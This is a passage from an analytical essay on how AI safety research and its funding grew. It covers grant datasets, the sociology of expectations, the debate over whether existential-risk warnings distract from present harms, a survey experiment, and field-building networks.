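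For more than half of the money, the dataset also gives little indication of which problems researchers studied. About $84 million has no specific research area, mostly because donors reported combined totals. Another $326 million is listed under "field-building", a category that includes Britain's taskforce, even though testing models was a large part of the taskforce's job.

The dataset exaggerates how fast the field grew because its compiler collected recent events in much more detail than old ones. Excluding grants, it has 5 events from 2005 to 2012 and 82 from 2024 to mid-2026. It also mixes grants with announced government budgets, such as Canada's C$50 million over five years, which the government may not have spent yet.

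Some dates need checking before anyone uses them to decide whether a claim or a grant came first. According to the compiler's history, Open Philanthropy emerged as a major donor from the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. But Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority only that March, and Musk's $10 million came earlier.

*Announcing Trace* describes a larger database with a much higher total of $2.8 billion, covering more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders since 2003. Manifund, the funding platform that hosts it, includes its own estimates for funders that don't publish their grants. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the subject labels and may have made mistakes. Trace is probably the better guide to total funding, but its labels are an unreliable basis for dividing that money between present harms and long-term alignment work.

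Staff numbers help explain why grants and papers match so poorly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the number of full-time technical safety workers rose from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Yearly safety preprints rose almost ninefold over the same period, from 427 to 3,813. The staff estimate starts from a list of known safety organizations, so it would miss a professor elsewhere who started writing about safety. There seem to be many such people. Of 954 safety papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences in 2026, only 150 had an identifiable connection to a known safety organization or funder.

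## Whether the claims steered research or followed it

Counts of papers and grants show when researchers changed subjects but not why. The sociology of expectations, which studies how statements about the future affect what people do now, offers a theory of how a public claim could lead researchers to change subjects.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements. He studied a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology, and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Expectations protected the AKZO project and shaped what it studied. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, a journal editorial that van Lente co-wrote, treated expectations as helping to bring a technology about,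 not just predicting it.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, described the process as a cycle. Someone offers a rather vague picture of what a technology might do. Others work out what it would have to do in practice, and these more specific requirements justify a protected project with its own funding. The cycle then repeats, and each time the gap between the promise and the technology may or may not narrow.

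The Future of Life Institute's grants moved from the general appeal in the 2015 letter to a list of problems, and then to a call for proposals with requirements that applicants had to meet. By 2018, even researchers proposing a project on robot arms and self-driving cars had to apply under the heading of AGI. Such a requirement can affect researchers even if they never believed the promise behind it.

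People usually make claims about AI's current phase to persuade others to expect something, though such a claim describes the present and so isn't quite a promise. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, thought expectations mattered most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has shown that it is useful and investors have to keep paying. If so, the theory should explain work on superhuman AI better than work on the faults of programs in use, because nobody could inspect a superintelligent machine, while Digital's engineers could see for themselves that XCON was hard to maintain.

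In safety research, claims about the future are often warnings rather than promises. Borup and Konrad noted that expectations in most fields are more hopeful than fearful. AI may be an exception, and Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asked why pessimistic stories about it had been so successful. Warnings, like promises, can produce requirements. Donelan compared ChatGPT's release to Sputnik, and her department's paper set out four areas of testing.

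Confirming the theory takes more than a promise followed by a grant. The funder should give the promise as a reason, and the terms of the grant should reflect it. It is hardest to show that the money or the researchers would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Case studies like van Lente's are better at showing how promises become requirements than how often this happens, because a promise that nobody acted on leaves little to study.

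Relabeling also makes it harder to tell whether the claims steered research or followed it. Borup and Konrad described nanotechnology as an umbrella term that gathered existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry, and some scientists found the label limiting. A funder's requirement may likewise change only how safety researchers describe their work.

The theory also implies that research should shrink when the expectations it depends on fail. Borup and Konrad described cycles of hype and disappointment, in which expectations lose their power to motivate and coordinate people, sometimes quite suddenly. The workshops on testing rule bases don't fit this pattern. They continued for years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, because companies still had expert systems to check.

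### Four other explanations

Better systems may have changed both what people said about AI and what they studied. Selman explained his colleagues' change of mind this way, and the fact that the technical advances were real supports his explanation. If it is right, researchers who hadn't heard a claim, or who disagreed with it, would have taken up the new problems at about the same time as everyone else. The research agendas of 2021 fit well, since at least two of the three teams were already working before the Stanford report appeared. But better systems don't explain why people who looked at the same models chose such different problems.

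Funders may also have been convinced before the claims appeared. Tallinn paid for the meeting that led to the 2015 letter, so at least one donor already was. If most donors were like him, funding should begin before a claim and shouldn't grow noticeably faster after it. Private grants for AI governance fit this pattern, growing faster before the release of ChatGPT than after it, although a few large grants could distort the comparison. This explanation also doesn't show how the donors formed their views.

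Perhaps researchers wrote the claims to win support for work they already wanted to do. The people who know a subject well enough to write its research agenda are often the people who will apply for the money. If so, an agenda should resemble its authors' existing work, and the money should reach them or their colleagues. The 2015 agenda fits both expectations, since it drew on MIRI's existing work and Open Philanthropy later funded a center under Russell, one of its authors. The claim could still be sincere, since someone who thinks a problem is urgent will naturally study it and seek money to do so. It could also have steered research, because a claim that succeeded in attracting money changed where the money went, even though it didn't start the research.

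A different kind of explanation is how academic conferences review papers. Reviewers have little time, and a better score on a shared benchmark is easier to judge than an argument about how a ministry should behave. Safety research should therefore grow fastest where a computer can score the results, whatever problems the public claims emphasize. Silva and Oduro's counts partly support this, since nearly all safety papers used automated metrics. But a computer can score many tests for dangerous capabilities too, and hardly any of the papers were mainly about them. Reviewers also presumably liked benchmarks just as much in 2020, when safety papers were still rare, so their preferences help explain which safety problems received more research, but not why safety research as a whole grew.

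### The distraction argument

If talk of catastrophe can attract money and attention to one kind of research, it might take them away from another. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the distraction argument, as critics make it in the press, in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, and technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves. Companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and politicians concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.
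2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

Critics of doomsday warnings about AI have made several arguments, and no single critic necessarily accepts them all. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial argued that doomsday talk encouraged countries to race one another and let a narrow group of executives dominate the discussion. Gebru called such warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that politicians could use distant dangers to draw attention away from their failures on present ones. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention. His support complicates the case for focusing on current problems, because a company that wants to avoid new rules for its most capable models can make the same case.

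Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI had risen almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than warnings about extinction. They also argued that executives are prominent in policy debates because they already have power and resources. Tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, even though they played risks down. The reply about investment is convincing, but the reply about executives misses part of the complaint, because executives who would be prominent anyway might still use their position to choose which risks people discuss.

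Swoboda and colleagues cited Google as evidence that companies pay attention to present harms. In February 2024, Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from the Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. So a company will act on a present harm that embarrasses it, but this is weak evidence about which harms companies commit to preventing, since few of their safety frameworks cover discrimination.

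The evidence about politicians is better, and it suggests that warnings about extinction did not crowd out everything else. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

The second premise is that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues replied that concern about a very large danger can lead people to consider many smaller ones that might contribute to it. They accepted that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might want to remove biased and toxic text from training data, which might do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group had a stake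 in the answer, but it concluded fairly cautiously that concerns about distraction "may be overstated".

Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge center for existential risk, answered *Nature* more directly in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to study the disaster, but it doesn't rule out that studying it makes things worse for people AI is already harming.

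Loi and colleagues thought reasoning of this kind caused the conflict. They accepted that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other in theory, but not while one way of calculating risk always put extinction first. Their complaint was about institutions, and they cited Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research, which they put at $336 million, and its fellowship program, which had placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement doesn't show that he would otherwise have chosen different priorities. Still, this version of the distraction argument doesn't depend on what the press or executives say, so most of the replies to the popular version don't address it.

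Several years earlier, Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, had asked what the two kinds of work might be competing for. Although she had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, she largely agreed with the critics about media attention. She thought coverage of advanced AI had done more harm than good and would have been very happy if journalists had stopped writing about superintelligence. She saw funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because donors such as Musk and Open Philanthropy were unlikely to pay for safety work that applied only to current systems. She also thought the long-term field was too small to drain talent from others, and that the two fields attracted different people, since those who cared most about social justice would tend to choose algorithmic bias and those most concerned with the distant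 future would tend to choose superintelligence.

Her argument about money is strong for private donors with settled interests. Foundations with other interests kept funding work on present harms. In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, ten of them announced more than $200 million for such work. But Krakovna also cited the economic and legal research in the institute's first grant round, and the next round excluded those subjects unless they concerned AGI.

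More importantly, governments had hardly entered the field when she wrote. A finance ministry isn't committed to either cause in advance, so Britain's taskforce on frontier models and its much smaller competition on discrimination, for example, could have competed for the same money. The groups of researchers may also be less separate than she thought, since many authors in Roytburg and Miller's network had worked on both subjects, at least under a broad definition of safety.

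### An experiment on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the argument about public attention. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

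Some participants saw no headlines. Each of the others read five headlines and their opening text about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

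Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they also rated AI as more capable of causing such harms, by 0.18 points, but the rise in the third study was smaller and could have been due to chance. Participants in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

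One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold (*P* = 0.051). The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Based on its figures, the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. This is evidence against a large distraction effect, but not against a small one.

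A commentator wrote in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that Hoes had checked the claim about distraction and that it "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry can't spend the same money on both. The few people who divide research budgets also hear from advisers and lobbyists for years, which may affect them quite differently from reading five headlines once.

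Public concern may not influence which problems institutions study. The participants worried most about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, yet the following year Britain's institute left bias off its research agenda to concentrate on crime and national security. To find out whether warnings of catastrophe change funding, researchers would need budgets from before and after a warning, and the proposals that funders rejected.

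### Recruitment, training and money

Organizations that can train and pay people may influence research more than any headline. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the people who work on AI safety, in roughly the narrow sense, as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced the community's ideas to research on existential risk, to effective altruism (a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good) and to longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). They also examined how the community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

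They illustrated the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. She then takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading the forums' papers on how to make such models safer. Her idea of which problems are urgent and many of her opportunities to work on them come from the same network.

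Money helped the network grow. Ahmed and colleagues described how the FTX Future Fund, a foundation tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many of the network's organizations and projects in 2022. The fund dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt, but the network survived. The older subjects that Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility worked on had fared worse when the group's foundation money ran out.

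Claims about AI's phase can have more effect inside such a network, because a reader persuaded by one can also find a course, a grant or a job there. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists *AI 2027* among the projects that explain safety concerns to large audiences, and notes that these projects are often someone's first introduction to the subject. The scenario is therefore both a forecast and a way of finding recruits, whatever its main aim.

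People inside the community give a practical reason for organizing this way. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal (2026) argued that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. She called this the multiplier effect. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, on a team that funds courses, student groups, workshops and career advice. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff, a third of the organization's grantmakers for AI. She thought such work could do harm, but expected it to do much more good if thoughtful people with enough experience ran it.

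Her argument works only if such programs change careers. In 2023 her team asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that the team funded. Among the 329 people in the published table, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, compared with 11% for Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and 4% for Bostrom's. Organizations seem to have mattered more than any one author, although the two are hard to separate. For example, the founder of Apollo, a group that tests AI models for deception, recalled that someone handed him *Superintelligence* in his first week at university.

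The survey would have missed people who attended the same programs and then went into unrelated work. Respondents also couldn't know what they would have done without the programs, and the team was partly evaluating its own grants. One person Bergal later asked about his career had joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there and become more worried as language models improved. Even he might find it hard to say how much the group and the better models each influenced him.

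Much of this network grew up outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. By then companies had overtaken universities in building language models, which gave people who wanted to influence those models another reason to work outside academia.

Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, including AI ethics, so their study can't show whether the safety community steers its members more than those communities steer theirs. The safety community's reach among academics also looks limited, since most recent conference papers on safety have no identifiable connection to its organizations or funders.
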